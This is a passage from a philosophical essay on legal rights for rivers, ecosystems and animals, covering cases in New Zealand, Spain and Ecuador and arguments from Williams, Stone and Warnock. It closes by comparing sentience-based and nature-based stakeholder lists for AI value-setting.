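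Restoration depends on the other protections, because we have to know what counts as damage before we can repair it. But Ecuador's constitution keeps restoring nature separate from compensating the people who depend on it. If a company poisoned a river and paid the fishermen for every lost catch, the river would still have a right to restoration. The constitution therefore does more than make up for people's losses, though it could be protecting the fish rather than the river. Spain's law makes this distinction less strictly, because it includes restoring "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from an ecosystem.

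This test isn't fair to someone who thinks the ecosystem has the interests, because removing everything alive removes the ecosystem too. The Spanish law explicitly grants rights to an ecosystem. But the test suggests that if a river has interests, most of them aren't interests of the flowing water.

### The river as kin

One of the four values in the New Zealand Act is "I am the River and the River is me". The Act explains this as an inalienable connection between the river and its tribes, who have a responsibility *to* the river and its well-being. In this Māori account, the relationship between the river and the people is not just an interest of the people, although it seems natural to classify it that way.

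Another value describes Te Awa Tupua as a single entity made up of many elements and communities, working together for its health and well-being. On this account, the people are the river's relatives rather than outsiders who care about it. If someone diverts the headwaters and the tribes can no longer fish where their grandparents did, the river and the people suffer a single loss.

New Zealand's *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu Claims (Waikato River) Settlement Act 2010* expresses a similar idea about the Waikato River. Its preamble says in Māori that the river belongs to the people and the people belong to the river. It calls the river a treasure that ancestors handed down and the living look after for their descendants.

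Feinberg might have treated Te Awa Tupua as he treated a state, by explaining its interests as those of its human members. This would show how the whole could have interests without a mind of its own. But it would leave out people's responsibility to the river, which is a large part of the Māori account. People usually accept obligations to their relatives without first working out what those relatives have at stake.

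A sceptic can reply that our human relatives do have interests, and that this is partly why we can owe them things. A council that doesn't already accept the Māori account probably can't learn from it that things can go badly for water, but the council can learn that listing the river and its people as separate stakeholders would misdescribe what those people believe they stand to lose.

The Act's definition of "health and well-being" includes economic as well as environmental, social and cultural well-being. Someone could therefore argue that a hydroelectric scheme would be good for Te Awa Tupua if it made the river's communities richer. The conflict between generating electricity and protecting fish would then be a conflict between two parts of the river's well-being.

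### Who decides what a river's interests are?

In New Zealand, the two-member office of Te Pou Tupua acts for the river. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one member, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. The members must act in the river's interests and consistently with its four values. An advisory group of three helps them.

The Act gives a separate strategy group the job of negotiating between the river's users. It has up to 17 members from tribes, local councils, conservation, tourism and other fields, including one appointed by the electricity company Genesis Energy. They are all supposed to advance the river's health and well-being, but only the two members of Te Pou Tupua speak in its name.

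The Mar Menor has more representatives, who sit on three bodies. The first has six people from the national and regional governments and seven citizens. The second has a member from each of eight municipalities and from groups that include farmers, fishers, trade unions and environmentalists. The third consists of independent scientists who work unpaid. Anyone may also go to court on the lagoon's behalf and can recover their costs if they win.

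Ecuador's constitution lets any person, community, people or nation call on the authorities to enforce nature's rights, instead of appointing guardians. According to the *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Rivers*, a provincial court enforced the rights of the Vilcabamba River in this way in 2011 and called for its rehabilitation.

The declaration would give every river at least one independent guardian to act solely on behalf of its rights. It would also come very close to listing rivers as stakeholders, because governments and private bodies would have to assess a river's "best interests, as determined by their legal guardians", and take them into account in every decision that concerns the river.

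Judges use the phrase "best interests" about children. A judge deciding where a child will live can ask whether the child is eating and sleeping, and whether the child is frightened of anyone. These facts matter to the child even if a guardian hasn't noticed them. It's much less clear what could matter to a river without its guardian noticing.

Suppose the valley's river has two conscientious guardians. One wants to remove the old weir because he thinks a river should flow freely. The other wants to keep it because it stops an invasive crayfish from spreading upstream. Biologists can predict how each choice would affect the native crayfish and the trout, but no other fact about the river seems to determine which guardian has understood the river's own interests. If those interests are whatever the guardians decide they are, then being able to name some isn't evidence that the river already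 had them.

### Would these texts stop the dam?

If the valley were in the Whanganui catchment, the council would have to take Te Awa Tupua's status into account and explain in writing how it had done so, but it could still approve the dam. Under the Act, nobody needs the guardians' consent to use water, which includes damming and diverting it. However, the authority that issues permits may decide that Te Pou Tupua is "an affected person".

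That phrase closely resembles the all-affected principle, but the affected person is the guardians' office, and the authority is free to decide that the office isn't affected. The guardians have more power over the riverbed. The Act transferred most of the Crown-owned bed to Te Awa Tupua, which isn't allowed to sell it, and builders may need the guardians' consent to use it. Existing permits and private property rights continue, so the old weir would stay.

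Ecuadorian judges would weigh the dam's purpose against its damage. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgment No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022) allows people to use nature on three conditions:

1. The use must help to provide the conditions for a good life, without endangering the good life of future generations.
2. It must employ the least harmful methods available.
3. The more it damages nature, the more important its contribution to a good life must be.

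The town's electricity would probably meet the first condition. The second would not be met if the company could supply the same power from wind turbines with less environmental harm. Under the third, judges would have to decide how much electricity justifies harming the river.

The declaration is stricter. It permits a new dam only if it's necessary for a compelling social and ecological purpose that people can't achieve by other reasonable means. The affected communities must also give free, prior and informed consent. This seems to give the villagers a veto, but it doesn't give the river's guardians one.

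The Spanish law appears strict too. Under it, the right to protection implies limiting or stopping activities that put the ecosystem at risk, and official acts that violate the law are invalid. Opponents challenged the law before Spain's constitutional court. They argued that the constitution treats the environment as something for public policy to protect, not as a holder of rights, and that the new rights violated legal certainty (Tribunal Constitucional, 2024).

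The court upheld the law on 20 November 2024, but lawyers still disagree about how much it adds. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) argues that only two essential parts seem to survive the ruling, the lagoon's representative bodies and everyone's right to sue on its behalf. That right could matter a good deal, because people can sue without first finding someone the pollution has harmed. But it gives the judge no guidance on what is good for a lagoon.

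### Estrellita

Protecting ecosystems can harm animals, as it does the feral pigs in Hawaii. The Ecuadorian court had to consider how the rights of nature apply to animals when it heard the case of a woolly monkey called Estrellita.

Ana Beatriz Burbano Proaño, a librarian, had kept the monkey Estrellita at her house for 18 years, since Estrellita was a month old. Keeping her without a permit was illegal. In September 2019, officials seized Estrellita and sent her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano, apparently unaware that Estrellita had died, asked a court for *habeas corpus*, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, so that Estrellita could come home.

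In January 2022 the constitutional court ruled by seven votes to two that animals hold rights under the rights of nature. According to Verfassungsblog's *Monkeys in Their Own Right* (2022), this was the first time the court had explicitly extended those rights to individual animals. Its argument was roughly this:

1. Nature as a whole has intrinsic value.
2. We can't recognise the value of the whole while neglecting the value of its elements.
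3. A wild animal is one of nature's elements.
4. So the rights of nature protect an individual wild animal, as well as its species.

Step 2 is doubtful because a whole can have a value that its parts lack. A cathedral can be magnificent although most of its bricks are ordinary. The step may also extend rights too far. The court counts water, air, land and light among nature's elements, so if every element has the value of the whole, each pebble in the valley should have rights too.

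The court had a better reason in its discussion of sentience. It distinguished a broad sense, in which plants are sentient because they respond to stimuli, from a strict sense, in which sentience requires a central nervous system and allows an animal to feel pain or pleasure. Estrellita was sentient in the strict sense, which gives us a reason to care about her as an individual that doesn't apply to a pebble. But the court didn't make sentience a condition for having constitutional rights, since it had already recognised rivers, forests and mangroves as having them.

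The court said that the law should protect animals mainly for their individual value, and not only for what they contribute to ecosystems. This sounds as if the individual comes first. But the judgment also requires an *ecological interpretation* of animals' rights, which considers each animal as part of a population, a community and an ecosystem. It follows that:

- a predator doesn't violate its prey's right to life
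- people may eat animals
- officials may control animal populations when there are scientific and ecological reasons, especially to remove invasive species that endanger an ecosystem

Under the last of these rules, Ecuadorian officials could shoot feral pigs to save a forest, though the pigs would still have rights and officials would need a good reason to kill them. In this kind of conflict, the court seems closer to the environmentalists than to the defenders of animal rights, despite what it said about the value of individual animals.

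Estrellita's case didn't really test this ranking. Her species is endangered and breeds slowly, so leaving her in the forest as a baby would have been good for both her and her species. Eighteen years later, what was good for her could have conflicted with what was good for her species. Burbano argued that Estrellita had never learned to live with other monkeys and might infect a wild troop with human viruses. The court held that officials should first consider returning a captive wild animal to its habitat, and look for a suitable keeper if that is impossible.

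The court also held that officials had violated Estrellita's right to physical and psychological integrity, because they seized and moved her without assessing her particular needs. One dissenting judge, Carmen Corral Ponce, objected that Burbano was using *habeas corpus* to restore an illegal captivity, and that the monkey had been dead for two months when Burbano applied. These are serious objections to the procedure, but they don't show that a living monkey has no claim to proper care.

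### Evidence that the laws have changed anything

The idea has spread. The *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Rivers* cites a 2006 ordinance in Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, and a 2019 ruling by Bangladesh's High Court that all the country's rivers have legal rights. After the Atrato case, Colombian rulings recognised the rights of the Cauca, the Otún and several other rivers, and *Los derechos de la naturaleza en Colombia* (Ramírez Cleves, 2025) surveys how the law there has developed since. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2025) acknowledged in a resolution that a growing number of governments and laws recognise such rights.

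It is much harder to show that having rights leaves rivers better off. If the Atrato becomes cleaner, that may be because judges ordered a clean-up, which they can do without giving a river rights. The communities had asked the court to protect their own rights to life, health, water, food, culture and territory. The court's summary places the orders to decontaminate the river and end illegal mining under the communities' rights, so the river's rights may have added little to those orders.

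They did help to create new institutions. According to ABColombia's *River Atrato First River in Colombia to be Awarded Rights*, a body of guardians now works to carry out the judgment, with the organisation SIEMBRA as its legal representative and adviser. *The Rights of the River*, based on fieldwork in Colombia, describes both friction and agreement in carrying it out. A better test of the ruling would compare mercury levels in the Atrato, before and after 2016, with those in similar rivers that have no rights.

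Spain took more than two years to regulate the Mar Menor lagoon's representative bodies, finally doing so in February 2025 with BOE's *Reial decret 90/2025, d'11 de febrer* (2025). *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025) argues that the decree exceeded the government's powers, and reports that Spain's Council of State warned against issuing regulations before deciding what kind of legal person the lagoon is. Plaza Martín (2025), in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, compares the lagoon's ecological crisis to the Hydra, the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

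The ruling in Estrellita's case came too late to help her, but it included orders meant to help other animals. The court gave Ecuador's environment ministry 60 days to write rules for seizing and keeping wild animals, and told the national assembly to debate and pass an animal rights law within two years of receiving a bill.

The Whanganui settlement remains part of New Zealand law, and Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* includes a clause about its effect. But the settlement Act wasn't designed to remedy all the tribes' grievances. One of these, according to Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, was the diversion of the river's headwaters to generate electricity. The Act preserved existing permits, so the diversion could continue under any that were still in force. If the operators apply for new permits, the river's guardians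 may get a hearing as an affected person, but they can't refuse them the water.

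## Can something be owed representation without having interests?

A parliament can appoint guardians for a river without first showing that anything is good for the river. But many defenders of rights of nature also hold that people owe duties to the river itself, so that someone who poisons it wrongs the river as well as the people who drink from it. Williams calls the strongest objection to this view the *no interest argument*.

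### The argument and its opponents

In slightly simplified wording, Williams's version goes like this:

1. Something can hold rights if and only if it is the kind of thing that has interests weighty enough to put others under a duty.
2. It can have such interests if and only if it can have a welfare.
3. Only sentient beings can have a welfare.
4. Rivers, forests and other environmental entities aren't sentient.
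5. So, by steps 3 and 4, they have no welfare.
6. So, by steps 2 and 5, they have no interests of this kind.
7. So, by steps 1 and 6, they can't hold rights.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of the first four steps.

- *Step 4.* On a Māori view, rivers and mountains have a living and spiritual force, which is something like sentience. Williams doubts that this could persuade people who don't already share that view.
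- *Step 3.* Johnson and others think that having goals is enough for having a welfare. A critic can then rewrite the step to say "sentient or goal-directed" and argue that rivers are neither.
- *Step 2.* The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer says that anything people can improve or damage has interests, including artefacts. But he thinks that holding rights also requires a certain moral status, and he treats sentience as one of its main signs, so this doesn't help the river.
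- *Step 1.* Williams denies this one himself.

Some supporters of these laws accept the conclusion that nobody owes the river anything. Stefan Knauß defends talk of nature's rights only as a means to reasonable social goals, and Mihnea Tănăsescu thinks such rights are about political relations between groups of people.

### Whose interests can support a right?

Step 1 comes from Raz, who held that someone has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for others to have a duty. Williams, following the philosopher Rowan Cruft, distinguishes two readings of "sufficient". On the *radical* reading, the interest's importance to the holder must be enough by itself to justify the duty. On the *permissive* reading, the benefits to other people of meeting that interest can also count. A journalist has a professional interest in protecting her sources, but that interest would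 hardly justify a legal right if the public didn't benefit from a free press.

Williams thinks the critic's objection fails on either reading. On the radical reading, only sentient beings can have rights, so rivers have none, but neither do corporations, states or universities. On the permissive reading, these institutions keep their rights because they benefit sentient beings, but a river can have rights too, because so many people and animals benefit when it is clean.

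The journalist is a poor model for the river because she has an interest of her own, and the public's interest only adds weight to it. Her case doesn't show that other people's interests can justify a right on their own when its holder has no interests. The corporation is a better model. It feels nothing, yet the law protects its property because society is supposed to benefit. If a corporation has an economic interest in some thin sense that doesn't involve welfare, a river could perhaps have an interest in clean water in the same sense. Williams's reply therefore depends heavily on how similar corporations and rivers are.

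### Does a river have members?

Feinberg's analysis lets the critic accept the radical reading without abolishing corporations. If a company's interests are shorthand for those of its members, its rights can rest on theirs. Williams expects critics to look for a difference of this kind, and replies that the argument would then lose its simplicity and much of its force. That loss seems small, since Feinberg's essay introducing the interest principle already included an account of corporations.

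A river might have members too. Kramm, in *A Tale of Two (and More) Models of Rights of Nature*, discusses a proposal along these lines by the legal theorist Visa Kurki. The legal person would be the collection of sentient beings that depend on the river, and its representatives would act for them. In the valley, these would include the trout, the villagers and probably the town.

But a company's charter defines its members and their common purpose. A law that gives a river officers can't give a common purpose to a trout and the heron that eats it. The members' interests might also favour the dam. The townspeople might do best by damming their river, just as shareholders sometimes do best by winding up their company. A guardian who added up everyone's interests could then be obliged to support the dam, which isn't what people want from a river's guardian. Listing the river as well as its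 members would also count the members' interests twice, as with the power company.

Kramm adds that Kurki's proposal doesn't fit the Whanganui settlement, which makes the river itself the legal person. Letting the river own itself helped end a stalemate between the Crown and the tribes about who had authority over it.

Christopher Stone, who made the classic case for giving nature legal rights in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), rejected the contrast between corporations and rivers altogether. He wrote in a footnote that the more we learn about firms, the more real they look and the more the individual human being looks like a legal fiction. This is hard to believe, because a firm that closes a factory can't suffer as its workers can. Williams also quotes Stone's remark that he can judge when his lawn needs water more surely than the Attorney General can judge whether the United States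 needs to appeal a case. Stone may be right, but Feinberg would say that the lawn needs water only in the sense that a car needs petrol.

### Duties that institutions direct

Williams concedes that a river probably has no interest strong enough to create a duty by itself. He argues that a river can still have legal rights, because a duty can be owed to someone in two ways.

A duty is *naturally directed* when a being's interest is enough to make others owe that being the duty, regardless of the law. You would owe it to Joe not to torture him even in a society that gave him no right against torture. A duty is *institutionally directed* when laws or social practices at least partly determine to whom people owe it. For example, a parent's right to child support rests partly on the child's interests, but because of the law, the payment is owed to the parent.

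Williams doesn't think institutionally directed duties matter less than naturally directed ones. Child support is institutionally directed and matters a great deal, while the naturally directed duty to thank a friend who buys you lunch is too weak to give your friend a right.

The institution doesn't have to create the duty, either. Destroying the river may have been wrong before any law covered it, even if it wronged no one in particular. A law could then turn the existing duty not to destroy the river into a duty owed to the river. Williams compares this with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that the general duty to provide education and health care is too vague to give anyone a right until institutions take it on. The comparison isn't exact, because O'Neill's institutions settle who *has* the duty, while a river law settles who is *owed* it. But Williams's basic idea seems sound, and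 it explains how a statute can give a river a right without anyone discovering something new about rivers.

A parliament could presumably direct duties to the old stone bridge in the same way. Kramm worries about views on which anything can be a legal person, because if the microbes in our bodies were legal persons, we would constantly violate our duties to them. He also considers the objection that an agreement to make unicorns legal persons would be a mistake about what unicorns are. Boot (2026) similarly says in *Rights of Nature* that rivers, mountains and ecosystems aren't the sorts of things that can bear rights. He would instead give people fundamental rights regarding the environment.

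Williams could answer that a parliament has no good reason to direct duties to microbes, and that there are no unicorns to protect. On his account, whether a river's rights are justified depends on how good the reasons for granting them are. Kramm takes one such reason from the philosopher Andrew Cohen. People who need nature to survive could refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't accept duties towards it, and others might accept these duties because they benefited from the bargain as a whole. But Kramm notes that such a bargain could still allow people to exploit nature as much as their own survival required.

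### Stone's conditions

Stone found more practical reasons in the law on polluted streams. For him, a thing holds legal rights only if some public authority will review actions that threaten it, and three further conditions are met:

1. It can bring legal actions at its own behest, in practice through a guardian.
2. The court must take injury to it into account.
3. Any relief that the court grants must benefit it.

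Streams met none of these under the common law. Only people who owned land downstream could sue, and they often had little reason to. A polluter might cost a hundred owners $100 a year each, or $10,000 in total, without any of them thinking a lawsuit worth the trouble. If the pollution does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year but the owners who sue can prove losses of only $3,000, the polluter may find it cheaper to pay them every year than to stop. Even owners who win a court order against the pollution can accept money not to enforce it. A guardian could sue for the full cost of cleaning and restocking the stream, and would have to spend the money on that.

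Stone recalls in his introduction to the 2010 edition that he first suggested rights for nature to regain the attention of a property law class. He then asked his library for a real case in which such rights would make a difference. The library found the Sierra Club's lawsuit against a $35 million Disney resort in Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California. An appeal court had ruled that the club couldn't sue, because it didn't claim that the resort would harm the club itself. The Supreme Court agreed in 1972, but Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone's article and arguing that the valley should be the plaintiff.

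This proposal does not require the resort to be bad *for* the valley. In Stone's 2010 restatement, a factory is liable if it changes the river from one state to another without justification, whether or not any human loses money. The river is affected in the causal sense, and the law provides a remedy. The stone bridge could meet all the conditions too, if it had a guardian, a claim for the cost of repairs and a fund to pay for them. Stone therefore shows that something without interests can have legal standing, and that this may be useful, but also that having standing is no evidence of having interests.

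### Interests without rights

Baard defends almost the reverse position, taken from Mary Warnock. She thought people should consider the interests of rivers and plants before destroying them, but wrote that "I cannot see how one can go much further". On this view, the council should treat the river as a stakeholder, but the river has no right to sue.

Warnock had seen what happens when nature has no place in a decision except as something people enjoy. She sat on Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution from 1979 to 1984. Oil slicks had driven puffins and other seabirds from the shores of Shetland, and she reluctantly argued that the birds were an "amenity", so that economists could include them in a cost-benefit analysis. She hated the word, which suggested car parks and picnic areas. Later she thought that people had come to recognise damage to the environment itself, without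 having to make litigants of the puffins or the beaches. (The puffins are an easier case than the beaches, since they can presumably suffer.)

Baard uses a distinction from Raz to explain why even a very valuable river might have no rights. A thing has *intrinsic value* if it is valuable for more than its useful results. It has *ultimate value* only if its value doesn't derive from its contribution to someone else's well-being. Raz thought a painting could have intrinsic value, but that this value came from what it adds to people's lives. We may therefore have a duty to preserve the painting without owing that duty to the painting itself. Only beings of ultimate value have interests that can impose duties on others.

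Raz put companion dogs in the same class as paintings, which is hard to accept because a stray that nobody loves still loses something when it starves. But we can keep his distinction between intrinsic and ultimate value and say he was wrong about dogs. The distinction shows that we can't infer rights from intrinsic value alone, though many advocates of rights of nature do. It doesn't show that a river's good, if it has one, lacks ultimate value.

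Baard also thinks that polluting a river can wrong it even if no person or animal is affected. Williams's example of the lunch suggests that this need not give the river a right, even though wronging something usually means failing to do what one owes it. You can wrong a friend by never thanking her, even though she has no right to your thanks. So Baard's position is coherent, but it will appeal only to people who already accept that being a good specimen of a river is good for the river.

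Stone wasn't persuaded that the law should adopt Warnock's limit. As Baard reports, Stone replied that corporations have standing without having intrinsic value, so anything with interests already has more than the law requires.

### People who share nature's interests

In his 1996 paper *Enfranchising the Earth, and its Alternatives*, Goodin suggested a way to represent nature without guardians or lawsuits. He thought that nature's interests might deserve representation in their own right, but that only people can vote. In his view, the best hope was that enough people with enough political influence would internalise nature's interests, that is, come to treat them as their own. An angler who wants the river to run free for the river's sake would vote with its interests in mind as well as her own.

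James Mill made a similar assumption when he left husbands to represent women's interests, and it served women badly. Women could at least object, but the river can't correct the angler if she misjudges what is good for it.

The proposal can work even if the river has no interests, because the angler only has to *take* an interest in it. But then her vote expresses her own concern about the river, which she already had a right to express. The river's protection would also depend on how many people cared about it.

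### Leaving the river out

Suppose a council meets to decide on a dam and nobody speaks for the river. A villager shut out of the meeting has a complaint whatever the law says, because her house is at stake. If the river has no interests, it has no such complaint. There could still be good reasons to give it a representative, such as protecting landowners whose losses are too small to fight over, or fish that nobody else will mention. But if the council ignores these reasons, it fails the landowners and the fish rather than the river.

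Suppose a law has given the river a guardian, and the council refuses to hear him. On Williams's account, the council has failed in a duty to the river. But parliament could abolish the guardian's office without wronging the river, though doing so could wrong people to whom the government had promised the office, as the tribes of the Whanganui could say. By contrast, repealing the villager's right to take part would wrong her, because her claim to be heard never depended on the law. Warnock would disagree about the river, since she thinks it has something at stake. If she is right, the river is affected in the ordinary sense and belongs on the list with or without a statute.

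Williams's permissive reading therefore can't be carried over from rights to the all-affected principle. Institutions can assign rights wherever that is useful, but the principle treats being affected as a reason for inclusion that exists before any institution acts on it. If a river counted as affected whenever people would gain from its having a representative, the council could put the bridge on the list for the same reason. Someone would also have to decide whether the gain was large enough, and we would need to know who should take part in *that* decision.

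## Why do sentience-based and nature-based approaches list different stakeholders for AI?

Suppose the council's planner asks an AI model whom the dam would affect. The model might name only the villagers and the town, or it might add the trout, the mussel species or the river. Its answer depends partly on *AI value-setting*, the process of deciding what values an AI system should act on and whose interests it should weigh.

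Most people who write about AI ethics have considered only humans. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Owe and Baum (2021) found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, or in 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021). In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) reviewed 72 AI ethics statements and found only one that discussed animals, from the Serbian government.

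People who want to expand the list of AI stakeholders disagree about what to add. Sentience-based approaches add every being that can feel, while nature-based approaches add ecosystems or the natural environment.

### The wording of the documents

The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the drafting of *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of workshops with over 500 citizens, experts and others. Its first principle is that AI "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". This covers trout if they can feel, and it would cover a sentient machine.

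The five rules under that principle are mostly about people, though, and cover matters such as working conditions and digital stress. The only one that mentions other creatures lets individuals pursue their preferences as long as they don't harm "other sentient beings". "Permit" is also a weak requirement, since a planning model that omitted the trout might comply as long as it didn't stop them from doing well.

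The declaration protects ecosystems under a separate principle on sustainable development. Its detailed rules mostly concern the energy, materials and waste involved in building and running AI. Someone could stretch the principle to cover advice about a dam, but its stated aim is the sustainability of the planet, and it doesn't treat the river as having a good of its own.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, makes "environment and ecosystem flourishing" one of four values in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021. It adds as a further reason, after the word "Furthermore", that ecosystems are necessary for people and other living beings to enjoy the benefits of AI. It also calls all its values desirable *per se*. So it seems to want ecosystems to flourish for more than their usefulness.

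Animals are less prominent in the Recommendation. Animal welfare appears in the preamble, in a long list of things that AI might affect, but isn't one of the four values. UNESCO's examples of stakeholders who should take part in governing AI are all human groups or institutions, such as governments, companies and youth groups. So under the Recommendation, developers should promote the good of ecosystems, but no one is responsible for representing them.

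OpenAI describes its mission in terms of people. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) compares the company's 2018 and 2026 principles and finds that both aim to ensure the technology "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to that mission. A model that followed these statements could still consider the trout, because a paramount concern doesn't rule out others, but the statements give it a reason to do so only if people care about trout.

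Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to a combined list. It includes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the things a model should weigh, and it counts harms to the world as well as to people. "The world" might include rivers or only those who live in it.

### What would a trout want if it knew more?

The most ambitious sentience-based proposal adapts *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. He suggested giving an AI far more capable than any human the goal of doing what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. The AI would model each person's mind in detail, work out how that person's wishes would change under these conditions, and act on the wishes that fit together.

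Yudkowsky would include only human beings who exist now. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes including every sentient being, among them wild animals and any digital minds that people may create. As in Sebo's rule, a non-negligible chance of being sentient is enough. The main argument is an analogy:

1. It would be wrong to give such an AI only the extrapolated wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men.
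2. This is because everybody else's interests would then count only as far as the executive, or men, turned out to care about them.
3. If the AI acts only on human wishes, animals are in the same position.
4. So it would be wrong to include only human wishes.

Some people, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that human preferences already include concern for the welfare of animals, much as James Mill thought that husbands' interests included those of their wives. Moret answers that factory farming has already shown how people treat animals when they have power over them. This is good evidence about people as they are, but weaker evidence about what they would want after long reflection. Still, assuming that reflection would fix the problem would be a large gamble.

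Moret also considers the objection that adopting this proposal would be undemocratic because most voters would reject it. He replies that, under the all-affected principle, all sentient beings have a democratic claim to have the AI take their interests into account, because it would affect them all. This supports including the trout, but it doesn't support excluding everything that isn't sentient, because Moret argues only that sentience is enough for inclusion, not that it is necessary.

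It is hard to know what extrapolating a trout's wishes would mean. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like, but replies that people can't work out their own either. The two cases still seem different, because a person might recognise her better-informed wishes as hers if somebody explained them to her, whereas a trout that could follow the explanation would have very little in common with an actual trout. It might be easier to consider the trout's present interest in cool, moving water.

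In an online reply to a critic, Moret accepts that without extrapolation, numerous creatures such as ants or dust mites might dominate the AI's goals, but thinks this is much less clear once the AI works out what they would want on reflection.

Beings that don't exist yet pose a similar danger. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create a trillion programs that wanted only to count to ten, and their satisfied wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Moret therefore wants the AI to act at each moment on the wishes of those who exist at that moment. This removes that reason to create the programs, but it also means that the wishes of a being whose life is full of suffering count only after that life has begun.

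Another worry is that predators, such as the heron in the valley that wants to eat the trout, would give the AI violent goals. Moret thinks the victims' desire to avoid intense suffering would count much more. If so, the AI might try to stop herons from eating trout, which would appall many people who love rivers.

Moret doesn't firmly recommend trying this. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice their suffering. People who prefer a human-only list might also fight the proposal and leave animals worse off.

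Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, ask for much less. They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without significant sacrifice, and that developers should therefore give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. A planning model that met this standard would suggest netting the crayfish before the builders drained the riverbed. It might not recommend against the dam itself, because the town would lose a lot without it.

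Neither proposal counts the river as a stakeholder in its own right, because the river has no wishes to extrapolate and no welfare in the sense used in these proposals. It would count only if sentient beings depended on it or cared about it.

### A stable planet, and for whom

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an "Earth alignment" principle for AI in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) lists its three criteria. AI should:

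- speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it
- give people fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without concentrating power
- strengthen trust and social cohesion, and provide reliable information for looking after the planet

The researchers address governments, companies and investors more than the people who train models. They want regulators to label an AI system as a high or unacceptable risk if it clearly threatens the Earth's stability. They also warn that efficiency can backfire, for example if smarter logistics reduces the emissions from each delivery but leads people to order so much more that total emissions rise.

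Takahashi Guevara, one of the researchers, wrote a Spanish summary of *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* that describes the aim as planetary stability for the benefit of humanity, in both the short and long term. So although the approach sounds as if it lists the planet as a stakeholder, this account treats the Earth like Feinberg's Taj Mahal, which custodians look after for the sake of people.

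Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, report that only 10 of 82 publications on AI and sustainability treated nonhumans as mattering for their own sake. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support "human and ecological flourishing", but they want this to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide for themselves what flourishing is. A river doesn't use AI, so someone else would have to decide what flourishing means for it.

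A nature-based document can therefore protect the river without making it a stakeholder. The comparison below uses the stronger nature-based approach, in which the flourishing of ecosystems matters in itself, as UNESCO seems to hold.

### Two answers to the planner

A model that followed each approach consistently would give the planner these lists:

| | Sentience-based | Nature-based |
|---|---|---|
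| Villager | yes, because she can suffer and enjoy her life | yes, because these documents protect people separately |
| Trout | yes, because it can probably suffer | only as part of the ecosystem |
| Crayfish | yes, if a realistic chance of sentience is enough | only as part of the ecosystem |
| Willow | no, because it presumably feels nothing | only as part of the ecosystem |
| Mussel species | no, because only individual mussels could feel | yes, as part of the valley's biodiversity |
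| River and its ecosystem | no, because they have no experiences | yes, because their flourishing is the value |
| Stone bridge | no, because it feels nothing | no, because people made it |
| Weir controller | no, because it presumably feels nothing | no, because people made it |
| Dead landowner | only if having once been sentient is enough | no, because his wishes aren't part of nature |
| The AI model itself | only if it may be sentient | no, because people made it |

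If a trout matters "only as part of the ecosystem", its death matters only if the river does worse without it. If another trout takes its place, the ecosystem is no worse off. A sentience-based adviser would object that the trout that died has still lost everything it had.

The lists overlap so little because the two approaches disagree both about whether to count individuals or wholes and about whether experience or healthy functioning makes something count. Other combinations are possible. A biocentrist counts individuals but doesn't require experience, and so would list the willow but not the mussel species. Someone who supports a nature-based approach therefore needs to defend more than the claim that unfeeling things can have a good, because that claim justifies listing the willow but not the river.

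Sentience-based approaches can include AI systems because a machine could in principle be sentient, and Moret explicitly includes digital minds. Nature-based approaches list only natural things, which excludes machines. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) proposes the Precarity Guideline, which gives living beings priority over AI and isn't based on the potential for suffering.

Owe and Baum are more open to machines. They think that AI itself could have intrinsic value, and that this is especially likely for advanced future forms such as brain emulations. Anyone who thinks that functioning is enough has to explain why it is enough in a forest but not in a well-built machine. Biocentrists faced the same difficulty with the weir controller.

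### Five thousand pigs

In many decisions the two approaches give the same advice. A model following either one would tell the power company not to poison the river, since that would hurt the fish and damage the ecosystem. But Mark Sagoff argued in 1984, in his paper on animal liberation and environmental ethics, that the agreement doesn't go very deep. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If animal suffering matters wherever it occurs, we should relieve it in the wild as well as on farms, when we can.
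2. Most wild animals die young, from hunger, cold, disease or predators.
3. So someone who takes animal suffering seriously should be willing to turn wild places into safer, managed ones.
4. Environmentalists want wild places to stay wild, and accept the deaths of individual animals to keep them that way.
5. So nobody can consistently be both an animal liberationist and an environmentalist.

Step 3 is open to two objections. People know little about how to manage a whole valley for the benefit of its animals, and a clumsy attempt could make them suffer more. Defenders of animal rights may also hold that we must not harm wild animals but have no duty to rescue them from one another. Sagoff's step 4 is stronger, because conservationists do kill animals to protect ecosystems.

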